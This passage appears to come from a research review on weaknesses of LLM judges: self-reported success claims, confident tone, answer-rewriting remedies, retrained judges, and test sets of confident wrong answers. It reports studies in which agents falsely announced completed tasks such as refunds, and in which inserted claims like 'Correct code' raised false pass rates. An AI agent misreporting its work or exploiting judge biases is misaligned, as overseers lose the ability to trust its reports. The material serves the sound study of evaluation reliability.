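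Other comments in the same experiment make the result harder to interpret. Some said that an expert had written the code and that it "guarantees a correct solution", a stronger claim than "Correct code", but they changed each judge's average false pass rate by at most about two points. One possible reason is that "Correct code" names no author and repeats one of the judge's two verdict options, "correct or incorrect". The judge may have treated it as a label from whoever prepared the test. If so, the comment worked more like an expectation cue than a candidate's claim about its own work.

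Moon and colleagues also describe a case in which the judge reasoned soundly about an incorrect program but still passed it. This resembles the over-trust Brown and colleagues found in judges that had read an expert's note.

As a countermeasure, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases for the Python problems and then work through each program on those cases without running it. With this method, the comment raised the false pass rate by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but it still raised the true pass rate by about 8. The method also made the judge reject more correct programs. Even without the comment, the true pass rate fell from 79.7% to 63.8%, while the false pass rate fell only from 36.5% to 30.3%.

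### Agents that announce a refund nobody received

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied self-reports that agents wrote on their own. The study covered 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers by using tools that change a database. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the required state. Of the 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed.

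Advani sorted the failed runs by searching their closing messages for set phrases, counting those such as "successfully" or "has been" as signs of a false success and those such as "I cannot" as signs of an honest failure. This produced 616 false successes and 753 honest failures. The other 361 messages matched both lists or neither. False successes made up almost half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Telecom was the only domain with such a check, so other differences between the tasks could explain the gap.

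Five judges then read about 300 of the runs and gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with a confidence level. Advani converted these into a failure score, so 90% confidence in success became 0.1 and 90% confidence in failure became 0.9.

The metric was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the judge gave a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and a guessing judge scores 0.5.

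| Judge | Full run | Closing message removed | All agent prose removed | Checklist | Turn-by-turn review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.576 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | 0.517 | 0.535 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.538 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.494 | 0.458 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.513 |

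No configuration scored above 0.65, even when the prompt warned that agents sometimes claim to have finished when they haven't. With about 100 runs of each kind, a score near 0.5 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08, so many of these scores are hard to distinguish from guessing.

Advani also gave three of the judges the full task specification and concluded that judges have the information they need but fail to use it. This conclusion rests on comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5's score with the specification (0.632) to its score with the closing message removed (0.640). But the prompt with the specification still included the closing message, so the specification's effect should be measured against the full run (0.576). By that comparison, the specification helped Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o a little and made no difference to Llama.

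The definition of failure may also explain part of the judges' difficulty. An agent can do what it announces and still fail, for example by refunding the wrong item. The phrase search doesn't distinguish this from a refund that never happened. A person who read 100 of the runs labeled false successes agreed with 92 of the labels.

### Did the closing message mislead the judges?

Advani argues that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. On a completion scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with assertive closings 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs in which the agent admitted failure.

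This gap is weak evidence of a bias. An admission such as "I'm unable to process this refund" is a good reason to think the task failed, and a judge that takes it into account will produce the gap even if confident claims have no effect on its verdicts. The gap hardly changed when Advani removed explicit markers of failure from the honest runs, but runs where the agent gives up may contain other signs of failure, such as a transfer to a human. A comparison with closings that neither claim success nor admit failure would be more informative.

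The removal conditions come closer to testing the explanation. If the closing message were the main reason judges missed false successes, they should have caught most of them without it. Removing it raised the AUROC for four of the five judges, but the average gain across all five was only 0.03. Removing all of the agent's prose helped three judges and hurt two. The judges also did badly on a second benchmark, AppWorld, where they saw only a list of the agent's calls to other programs and no closing message.

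The AUROC can stay the same even when a confident closing tilts verdicts, because it depends only on how the judge ranks the runs. If an assertive closing lowered every failure score by 0.2, the ranking would not change, but more failed runs would pass. Such an effect is plausible because real successes usually end with a confident message too. Comparing the false pass rate with and without the closing would reveal it, but the paper reports only AUROCs for the removal conditions.

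In a small follow-up test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of failed runs that had admitted failure so that they claimed success, and left the rest of each run unchanged. Two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs (24%). This is more direct evidence that a closing message can change a verdict. But the rewrite removed a true admission as well as adding a false claim, and the judges did not evaluate the original runs a second time, so it is unclear how many verdicts would have changed by chance.

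The transcripts did contain signs of failure that the judges missed. A simple classifier based on words and two-word phrases, trained on labelled runs, reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on unseen tasks from its training domain. Its AUROC fell to 0.70 or below when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead leaves the judge unchanged and revises its rubric until its verdicts better match known outcomes.

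### A randomized test

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested the effect of natural self-reports directly, and predicted that they would raise the false pass rate. The test used 21 coding agents and 100 real software issues, which gives 2,100 patches, or proposed code changes. The judge graded each patch in three versions, in random order:

- the patch alone
- the patch with the agent's own final message about it
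- the patch with the same agent's final message about a different issue

Each judge could read the issue and the patch but could not run the code. The software's own tests had already determined whether each patch worked. The table shows by how many percentage points the agent's own message changed pass rates. Each judge had about 820 wrong patches.

| Judge | Change in false pass rate compared with the patch alone | 95% interval | Change in true pass rate compared with the patch alone | Change in false pass rate compared with an unrelated message |
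|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.47 | −4.16 to +0.99 | −0.47 | −1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.49 | −2.84 to +1.67 | −0.39 | +0.24 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.61 | −1.83 to +3.51 | −0.39 | +0.73 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. Based on the intervals, an average rise of more than about 3.5 points in the false pass rate is unlikely, whereas the "Correct code" comment caused rises of at least 8 points. Claude Opus 5.5 has only partial data because of an outage, and its 0.69-point rise is too uncertain to show much.

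The false pass rates had plenty of room to rise. In Li's main experiment, where judges saw only the patch, the median false pass rate across agents was about 66% for Gemini and GPT-5 mini and 40% for GPT-6 Sol. Some of the "wrong" patches may have worked, because software tests can be too narrow. Such mislabeling probably doesn't hide a large effect, since the message made no clear difference to verdicts on patches with either label.

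The result is still an average over all the agents' messages, so it doesn't isolate those that explicitly claim success. Effects on individual agents could also cancel out. With Gemini as the judge, these effects ranged from −20 to +11 points, slightly wider than chance would usually produce, but the other two judges showed no such pattern.

### What could reconcile the findings

The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Li found that adding a natural message hardly changed verdicts, and Advani found that removing one hardly improved the judges' ability to recognize failure. The large effects came from claims that researchers inserted or rewrote.

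Inserted claims may be blunter than natural ones. If this is the reason, "Correct code" should raise the false pass rate even for Li's patches and judges, and ordinary final messages should have little effect when attached to Moon's programs. How the prompt presents the claim could also matter. Li's prompt put the message in a block marked as the agent's final message, while Moon's comment had no stated source. If presentation does matter, moving the same sentence from the marked block into the code should make it more persuasive.

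A candidate's claim to be correct may also need supporting reasons to sway a judge. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 judges the same answers to questions about images, either alone or with a supporting explanation. A plain explanation raised the average pass rate from 57.6% to 70.3% for wrong answers and from 76.7% to 87.4% for correct ones. Generic text with no specific support made judges slightly stricter. More persuasive rhetoric had no additional effect, so the judges seem to have responded to the reasons rather than the tone.

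When Cai and colleagues attached an explanation from a different question, all 14 judges became stricter. Li's judges hardly reacted to a message about a different issue, which suggests that they based their verdicts almost entirely on the patch. If reasons matter most, a final message that explains why the patch works should influence Li's judges more than one that only announces success.

The results may also differ because Li's judges saw the whole patch, while Advani's had to infer the state of a database from the agent's actions and the tool outputs. If this explanation is right, a self-report should lose its influence when the judge can see the final database, and gain influence when the judge sees only a summary of a patch.

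In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in simulated customer-service runs, including four kinds that left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply couldn't tell runs with these four kinds of fault from clean ones. When told to check each step, the same model caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. Advani's judges gained little from turn-by-turn review, perhaps because natural failures are less obvious than planted ones.

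But access to the evidence can't be the whole explanation. Moon's judges could read every line of the short programs, and Brown and colleagues misled judges that could query the database themselves. Access also doesn't guarantee that a judge can tell correct work from incorrect work, since Li's judges passed many bad patches even when no message came with them.

The age of the judges may also matter. Moon's judges date from 2024 and early 2025, while Li's include models from 2026. If newer judges are more resistant, Moon's test should have little effect on them. Farrag notes that reasoning models judge code better than other models, and gives this as one reason to remeasure older effects. Two of the newer judges in the image experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, passed fewer wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna became more lenient on a separate set of questions.

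However, the results don't divide neatly by model age. GPT-5 mini, which was unaffected by self-reports in Li's experiment, is slightly older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed its verdict on 24% of Advani's rewritten runs.

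## Removing confidence language before judging

If a judge reacts to how sure an answer sounds, one remedy is to remove the confidence language before the judge reads the answer. A rewriter, usually another LLM, turns both "It is definitely Canberra" and "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra" into "It's Canberra", and the judge grades the rewritten version. This is hard because some hedges are part of the answer's content, and the rewriter has to keep those while changing the tone.

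### The procedure

1. Find the hedges and strengtheners. A word list is a cheap start. The one in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts "might", "perhaps" and "probably" as hedges, and "clearly", "definitely" and "undoubtedly" as strengtheners. It ignores a match if a negation comes within the three words before it, so "not clearly" doesn't count as a strengthener. But this list misses "I think", and it would catch the "may" in "guests may bring a dog", which expresses permission. A person or an LLM therefore has to review the matches and look for phrases the list missed.

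2. Rewrite both kinds into plain assertion. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) has a usable prompt, although its purpose is to hide whether a person or an AI wrote a sentence of peer review. The prompt tells the rewriter to preserve the content and remove modal hedges and emphatic adjectives, among other things. A second pass covers only sentences that still match a listed pattern, so clean sentences don't get paraphrased twice. The paper's stricter prompt, which allows only factual statements of 12 to 18 words, goes too far for grading. In its own example, a recommendation to add an experiment becomes a statement that the experiment is absent.

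3. Check that every claim, number and condition survives. A program can compare the numbers, and a person or another model can compare the rest. The check should also look for additions. *SGHA* (2026), which puts research proposals into a common format before judging, has a good rule for this. If the original system didn't produce a field, the field stays marked as not provided, and nobody fills it in.

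4. Judge the rewritten text. Every answer should go through the same rewriter, even if it has no confidence language, because rewriting has side effects.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured the side effects of rewriting responses with an LLM. They had an LLM reverse the sentiment of a set of responses, then reverse it again. A reward model scored the twice-rewritten responses differently from the originals, because the rewriter had also changed things like typos, length and formatting. If a developer rewrites only the hedged answers, only those answers get these extra changes.

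The same problem affects anyone who tries to measure how much a hedge costs by comparing an original answer with its rewrite. Reber and colleagues' solution is to compare two rewrites. For an answer that was originally hedged, this gives

effect of the hedge = score(plain rewrite with a hedge put back) − score(plain rewrite)

The rewriter has now polished both versions, so the effects of polishing tend to cancel out. This works if the side effects are similar in both directions and add the same amount to the score whether or not the answer is hedged.

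### A worked example

Suppose the question is how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the candidate replies, "I think cooked rice keeps for three to four days, if you chill it within two hours."

| Wording | What it does | Action |
|---|---|---|
| "I think" | Describes the speaker's certainty | Remove |
| "three to four days" | States a range | Keep |
| "if you chill it within two hours" | Limits when the claim is true | Keep |

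The correct rewrite is "Cooked rice keeps for three to four days, if you chill it within two hours." A careless rewriter might produce "Cooked rice keeps for four days", which drops the lower end of the range and the chilling condition. If the rubric requires the two-hour limit, the judge would be right to fail this sentence, but the candidate would get a FAIL for the rewriter's omission.

A useful test for whether to remove a phrase is whether it describes the speaker or the world. "I think" describes the speaker, so it can be removed. The "may" in "aspirin may cause stomach bleeding" is about aspirin, and removing it would make the sentence claim that aspirin always causes bleeding. Words such as "usually", "about" and "up to" nearly always have to stay.

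### What happened when researchers rewrote answers first

*RealMath-Eval* tested whether rewriting solutions could correct bad grades. The researchers took 72 student solutions that the judge had misgraded by at least two points and had them rewritten in a standard format with the same logic. Afterward, 64 of the grades were still at least two points off, and only two were exactly right. Some of the eight improvements might have happened if the judge had simply graded the original solutions again. The judge mainly had trouble following unusual reasoning, which is error rather than bias, so changing the style couldn't do much. The experiment left out solutions the judge had graded well, so it can't show how often rewriting makes good grades worse.

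Rewriting had more effect on a real bias in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025). Five judges compared their own answers to reading-comprehension questions with other models' answers. The judges, especially the larger ones, often preferred their own answer when it was wrong. Replacing two words in a judge's answer with synonyms made the answer harder for that judge to recognize, and the judges then chose the other model's correct answer more often. People who checked 500 examples rated the original and edited versions as equal in quality.

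Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer. The judge's preference for its own wrong answers grew stronger. They attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with once both looked alike. Removing confidence language could have a similar effect. A judge that can no longer use tone has to rely more on its own beliefs, which helps only if those beliefs are right.

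*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) equalizes style even more strictly. GPT-4.1 writes two responses that must be identical except for the core of the answer, which it puts between tags. It then checks whether anything outside the tags gives the answer away. This suits short answers in an experiment, but in a long answer the judge is often supposed to grade the reasoning outside the tags.

Formatting is easier to remove than confidence, because bold type and headings rarely change a claim. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (2026) found that four of five LLM judges preferred the formatted version of an answer 73% to 97% of the time, while people preferred it 57% of the time. It recommends standardizing the format before judging or telling the judge to ignore it.

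None of these experiments tested the full procedure of removing hedges and strengtheners before a judge gives a PASS or FAIL. They support using light edits and checking them, but they don't show how much removing confidence language would improve accuracy.

### How rewriting fails

A model that rewrites answers to remove confidence language may also correct them. If a candidate writes "I'm not certain, but the first prime above 50 is 51", a capable rewriter may remove the hedge and change 51 to 53. The candidate then gets credit for the rewriter's correction. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the rewriter corrects 5% of them. If the judge passes 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, those 20 corrections raise the pass rate by 1.3 percentage points.

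In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model accidentally repaired the worse of two replies to a user who had written "I want to argue with you". The model was supposed to make the reply more attractive without making it better. Instead, it produced a well-organized guide to arguing that was more useful than the other reply. An automatic filter caught this case, but in their benchmark, rewriting had changed which answer was better in 3 of 100 pairs that passed the filter.

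Hiding the question from the rewriter would make it less likely to repair the answer, but would also make it harder for the rewriter to tell which hedges matter. It is safer to let the rewriter only delete marked phrases and fix the grammar around them.

Removing only the hedges leaves strengtheners in place. A judge that favors certainty would then still prefer "undoubtedly 51" to "53".

Removing both hedges and confident phrases still doesn't produce a neutral tone, because a plain statement sounds fairly sure. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, GPT-4o passed more correct answers when they were plain than when they were hedged, but it also passed more wrong ones. Removing every hedge should therefore raise the pass rates of both correct and wrong answers, which a developer mainly concerned with keeping wrong answers from passing might not want.

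Removing confidence language can also turn an abstention into a guess, as when "I don't know, but if I had to guess, 53" becomes "53". If the scoring deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions, the candidate can then lose points for an answer it didn't commit to. The developer should identify abstentions before the rewriting starts. The rewriter must also keep both years in an answer like "1912 or 1913, I'm not sure which".

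Finally, in some tasks, removing expressions of uncertainty removes part of what the judge should be grading. In a weather forecast, "a 70% chance of rain" is the answer, and in medical advice, "this is probably a virus" is a different diagnosis from "this is a virus".

Removing confidence language doesn't help with self-reports either, because the remaining claim is still unverified. Deleting the claim itself is a different intervention, and Advani found that deleting agents' closing messages did little to help judges recognize failure.

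### Scoring correctness and calibration separately

If the doubt expressed in an answer matters, the developer can grade it separately. One judge receives the rewritten answer and grades only its correctness. Another model receives the original wording, without the reference answer or the first verdict, and rates how confident it sounds. The developer then compares the two results to measure calibration, or how well the candidate's confidence matches its accuracy.

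Suppose two candidates each answer 100 questions, get 70 right and hedge 30 of their answers.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 70% | 70% |
| Correct when hedged | 10 of 30 (33%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Correct when not hedged | 60 of 70 (86%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |

Readers can use A's hedges, but not B's, to spot likely mistakes. A single judge that penalizes hedging would lower both candidates' scores, and one that ignores tone would rate them equally. With separate scores, the developer can see that the candidates are equally accurate but A is better calibrated.

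The second model needs a consistent way to classify hedges. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* includes a prompt that merges variants such as "possible" and "possibly" but separates phrases with meaningfully different confidence levels. Even then, calibration can only be measured over many answers, so a grader judging one answer can at most check whether the doubt fits the available evidence.

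The case for separate scores is an argument, not an experimental result. The method also requires an extra model call per answer, and the rewriter's errors still affect the correctness score.

### Correcting the ranking afterwards

Other methods leave the answer unchanged. The least intrusive lets the judge react to style, then corrects its verdicts statistically. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) did this for answer length and the density of headings, bold type and lists. After the correction, making a model's answers more detailed no longer gave it an advantage, and the judge's ranking of models agreed 98.6% with a human ranking corrected the same way.

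A developer could add counts of hedges and strengtheners to the list of features, although the paper didn't test this. But the correction applies to comparisons between models and can't show which individual answers should have passed.

### Making the judge write down its evidence

Tapwal and colleagues compared three judging protocols when one of two summaries had a more assertive tone:

- In the direct verdict, the judge chooses the better summary or a tie, then briefly explains why.
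- In the criteria-guided protocol, the prompt also tells the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- In the evidence-first protocol, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only notes and quotations that it wrote beforehand and can't change. The totals decide the verdict.

Most experiments used two paraphrases of the same content, so a tie was usually the right verdict. The judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

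The anchoring score measures how much of the change in verdicts goes towards the assertive summary. Let T be the increase in the share of verdicts for that summary, O the increase for the other summary and E the increase in ties. A decrease counts as zero. Then

anchoring score = T / (T + O + E)

Suppose the judge picks each summary 40% of the time before the change of tone and calls a tie 20% of the time. Afterwards, it picks the assertive summary 46% of the time, picks the other 30% of the time, and calls a tie 24% of the time. T is 6, O is 0 and E is 4, so the score is 0.60. If the only change had been one verdict in 100 moving from the other summary to the assertive one, the score would be 1.00. The score therefore needs to be read alongside T, which shows the size of the shift.

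| Protocol | Anchoring score | Shift towards the assertive summary (T) | Explanations that echoed the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0.35–0.65 | 4–11 points | 48–67% |
| Criteria-guided | 0.90–0.96 | 8–14 points | 50–70% |
| Evidence-first | 0.00–0.15 | 0–2 points | 18–26% |

The ranges cover the five judges. Naming criteria made the judges more sensitive to tone, possibly because an assertive summary seems to deserve a higher mark for fluency. Even with named criteria, the shift was at most 14 points, much smaller than would be expected from an anchoring score of 0.96.

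Without any cue, judges using the evidence-first protocol called 82% to 94% of pairs a tie, while judges giving a direct verdict almost never did. A tie is appropriate for two paraphrases, but a judge that calls nearly everything a tie will also look resistant to tone. The confidence test doesn't show whether the protocol still finds real differences. The paper also reports no confidence intervals.

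A judge that must answer PASS or FAIL can't declare a tie. A developer could adapt the protocol by giving the notes to a second model that never sees the answer, so that it encounters the answer's tone only in the quotations. This adaptation is untested, and asking for evidence doesn't always help, as Brown and colleagues found when they tried an evidence checklist against reviewers' notes.

### Telling the judge to ignore hedging

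Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, tested prompts and training on simulated job interviews. They wrote a confident and a hedged answer to each of 100 questions, mostly for software engineers. Seven models scored the answers from 1 to 5, in 20 interviews of ten random questions for each style. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, which is about 20% lower. (The abstract's figure of 25.6% is roughly how much higher the confident scores were.)

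Some of this gap reflects differences in content. In one pair, the confident candidate uses "task management tools" and sets clear priorities, while the hedged candidate only tries to prioritize and keep track of deadlines. The confident answer names a method that the other lacks, so a higher score may be fair. The rubric also asked for clarity and depth, and one of the interview categories was verbal communication.

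The researchers tried three remedies. The first was an instruction not to let hedging affect the score. The second added step-by-step reasoning and three pairs of answers that should receive equal scores. The third was fine-tuning, or further training, which they could do for only five of the seven models, so the table also gives the averages for those five alone.

| Remedy | Gap, all seven models | Gap, the five fine-tuned models |
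|---|---|---|
| None | 0.666 | 0.551 |
| Instruction | 0.596 | 0.485 |
| Instruction, reasoning and examples | 0.516 | 0.421 |
| Fine-tuning | not available | 0.228 |

For the same five models, fine-tuning cut the gap by 59%. The paper's figure of 66% compares the five fine-tuned models with all seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had by far the largest gap at 1.30. Reasoning and examples widened the gap for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, while for OLMoE they reduced it far more than fine-tuning did.

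The examples in the prompt also treat different claims as equal. One pairs "I always take initiative" with "I try to take initiative", and another pairs "I know how to use Python and SQL" with being "fairly comfortable" with them. A judge that follows these examples may overlook differences in what candidates say they can do.

Fine-tuning has a more basic problem, which is that its training objective didn't depend on which score was correct. It rewarded the model for giving the two versions similar scores and similar internal representations, with a small penalty on high scores. A judge that gave every answer a 1 would satisfy this objective perfectly. All the answers were also meant to be good, so a smaller gap between the two versions' scores doesn't show that the judge could still recognize a bad answer.

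### Training on answers with misleading cues

Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by training judges to pick the better answer. They started with pairs of a better and a worse answer, and had GPT-4o write additional bad answers, each with subtle mistakes and a feature that might mislead a judge, such as an assertive tone. They then used GPT-4o to check that the original better answer was still the best, and removed the 11.9% of generated examples that failed this check.

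The researchers first trained the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on sample reasoning by GPT-4o, with 100 examples for each kind of bias. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of one point for choosing the better answer and a penalty of half a point for a badly formatted response. For comparison, they trained another copy the same way but without the misleading examples. The table averages over all twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench, so it doesn't isolate the effect on confidence.

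| Judge | Harmful flips | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 37.1% |
| Trained without misleading examples | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| Trained with misleading examples | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows. The misleading examples roughly halved the harmful flips, but lowered the score on JudgeBench, a general test of judges, by 3.7 points and scores on three other general benchmarks by 0.7 to 2.5 points. Adding misleading examples until they were as numerous as the ordinary ones didn't reduce harmful flips any further, and accuracy on RMB, one of those benchmarks, fell to 53.2%, compared with 61.6% with no misleading examples.

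Reward models showed a similar pattern. For one based on Qwen2.5-7B, the misleading examples cut harmful flips from 30.4% to 12.2%. They also lowered its accuracy on the JudgeBench benchmark from 62.3% to 58.3%, although its accuracy on RewardBench rose by 3.2 points.

If the judge had simply learned to ignore the cues, it should be about equally accurate with and without them, but in the table both it and the reward model were five points more accurate with them. In the training examples that GPT-4o wrote, the misleading feature always belonged to a bad answer, so the judge may have learned to treat an assertive tone as a sign of a mistake. The filter on the test pairs could explain part of the difference, since it kept only rewritten pairs that a strong judge had ranked correctly. But if the judge did learn to distrust confidence, it will sometimes fail a correct answer for sounding sure.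 Training examples in which the assertive answer is right as often as it is wrong would remove the incentive to learn this.

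## Building test sets of confident wrong answers

A developer who has reworded a rubric, removed confidence language or retrained a judge needs to know whether the judge still passes wrong answers that sound confident. Overall agreement with human labels is a poor measure of this because such answers are usually so rare that a judge can misjudge most of them with little effect on the agreement rate.

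Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct. It passes 95% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones, so it is right 95% of the time. Now suppose 20 of the 400 wrong answers are emphatically confident, and the judge passes 14 of those instead of one. Its false pass rate on emphatic answers is 70%, but its overall accuracy drops only to 93.7%.

Ordinary traffic may contain even fewer confident wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues classed only 2.1% of their models' wrong answers as assertive, so a random sample of 200 wrong answers would include about four. A test slice, a labelled subset built to expose one weakness, includes enough assertive wrong answers to measure.

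Very different judges can also have similar overall scores. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B agreed with people on 77.9% of pairs in PandaLM, a set of ordinary preferences, and the much larger Qwen3-32B agreed on 76.9%. On LLMBar, where the worse answer often looks better, the small model scored 46.3% and the large one 67.8%. In an extreme case from *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge with 58.1% accuracy gave the same answer to every item.

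A single agreement or accuracy score also may not show whether a judge's errors are mostly wrong passes or wrong fails. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared judges by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had similar scores, 0.726 and 0.715, but Gemini wrongly failed more than three answers for each one it wrongly passed, while GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 1.3. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, a longer and more detailed prompt cut the share of errors that were wrong passes from 81.3% to 52.4%, with almost no change in accuracy.

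### How to build the set

1. Collect right and wrong answers whose correctness comes from software tests, reference answers or experts, not from a judge. Real mistakes are better than planted ones, because Mahmud's judges missed more of the real bugs. The rubric and the labels also have to use the same standard.

2. Write a hedged, a neutral and a confident version of every answer, whether it is right or wrong. The claim must stay the same in all three. Changing "usually" to "always" makes the answer say something new, so it doesn't test tone. All three versions should go through the same rewriter and have a similar length.

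3. Have people confirm that the label still holds for each version and that the wording sounds natural. They shouldn't see any judge's verdict. If a hedge has turned an answer into a refusal, they should repair or drop it. A model can help with this check, but confident wording may sway it too.

4. Keep part of the set hidden until the end. The split should be by question, so that all versions of an answer stay on the same side. The developer can revise the rubric using one part and run the final check on the other. Revising again after seeing the final results makes the second part useless as an independent check.

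Step 1 is harder than it sounds because test results may mislabel answers. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of coding patches, using the project maintainers' fix for comparison. It disagreed with the test result for 23.4% of the failed patches that most judges had passed, and for 49.1% of the successful patches that most judges had rejected. Where the judges and the tests all agreed, it disagreed with only about 3% of the results. GPT-5.5 can also be wrong, but a person should check the disputed cases before adding them to a test set.

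Li also found a case where the labels and the judge prompt used different standards. The labels for some customer-service runs depended on the final state of a database, but the judge also had to check whether the agent had followed company policy. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 Claude 3.5 Sonnet conversations that were labeled successful. In 31.7% of these rejections, it cited a rule against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. GPT-4o was 9.0 points worse than Claude on retail tasks according to the labels, but GPT-6 Sol rated it 17.8 points better. Treating those labels as the truth would count some justified rejections as mistakes.

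*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers practical lessons for steps 2 and 3 from building the JudgeReva test set. GPT-4o expanded 2,092 correct answers into short explanations and wrote a flawed counterpart to each. When the researchers had a Claude model write the flawed answers for part of the set, scores fell by up to 40 points, though the judges' ranking stayed much the same on four of the five measures they could compare. A pass rate therefore depends partly on who wrote the test set, so it is safer to use several writers.

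Most judges scored above 90% on the full JudgeReva set, so the researchers also made two harder subsets. One contains 245 items that at least one of their seven judges got wrong. This is a quick way to find difficult items, but it lowers the scores of the judges used to select them. The other contains 139 items that Gemini 2.5 Pro made harder without using any judge's mistakes, which allows a fairer comparison.

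### Why confident wrong answers aren't enough

A judge can score well on a test set of confident wrong answers without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the share of answers that each of four hypothetical judges passes.

| Judge | Right, confident | Right, hedged | Wrong, confident | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores tone | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| Favors confidence | 97% | 80% | 35% | 10% |
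| Distrusts confidence | 75% | 96% | 8% | 30% |
| Fails most answers | 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% |

If the test set contains only confident wrong answers, the two judges at the bottom score best. Adding hedged right answers identifies the judge that fails most answers and shows how much the second judge penalizes doubt. The judge that penalizes confidence still scores very well, because it passes nearly all the hedged right answers. The set also needs confident right answers to reveal that judge's bias.

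A set of pairs likewise needs some in which the confident answer is right, as EMBER has.

Hedged wrong answers belong in the set too. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B as a judge of captions that describe how someone speaks. Hedging made the rubric for invented details less effective at catching them, although the hedged captions still scored badly on other criteria. A judge may treat "this might be an angry voice" as too tentative to be false.

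### Existing sets that separate style from correctness

Several public test sets measure whether a judge can reject an appealing but flawed answer, or identify a correct one when style gives few clues.

- LLMBar has 419 pairs of responses to an instruction. Many of the responses that fail to follow the instruction have misleading surface appeal.
- RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, which *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) breaks down into 529 on math, 441 on safety, 228 on code and 129 on chat. According to *FastGuide* (2026), the worse response contains a small but decisive error, unsafe guidance or an unnecessary refusal. Each response comes in three styles, so there are nine comparisons per prompt. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports separate scores for easy, normal and hard comparisons. In the hard ones, the worse response has the more polished style.
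- JudgeBench has 350 pairs of right and wrong answers on general knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. One model wrote both answers in each pair, which limits the differences in style. It therefore mainly tests whether the judge can find the error.
- JudgeBench-Pro has 1,178 pairs. It comes from *BiasScope* (2026), which uses LLMs to search for unknown biases in judges, and its pairs include features meant to trigger such biases.
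- RewardBench 2 asks for the best of four responses in areas such as factuality, math, safety and precise instruction following. It isn't designed around style. The original RewardBench comes closer in one subset, Chat-Hard, which emphasizes prompts where the better response is less sycophantic or refuses.
- JudgeReva pairs a correct answer with one that contains a planted error, such as an invented fact, an overclaim or a missing qualification. It also has polished versions and versions in which padding roughly doubles the length of the wrong answer.

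The table's LLMBar scores come from Yang and colleagues, and its JudgeBench scores come from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores for RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The other two rows come from Li and colleagues.

| Set | Guessing | A stronger judge | A weaker judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 50% | GLM-5.1: 90.0% | Qwen3-32B: 67.8% |
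| JudgeBench | 50% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 96.4% | GPT-4o: 66.7% |
| RM-Bench | 50% | Qwen3.5-27B: 89.8% | GPT-4o: 73.1% |
| RewardBench 2 | 25% | Qwen3.5-27B: 81.1% | GPT-4o: 64.9% |
| JudgeBench-Pro, right in both orders | 25% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 71.4% | GPT-4o: 11.0% |
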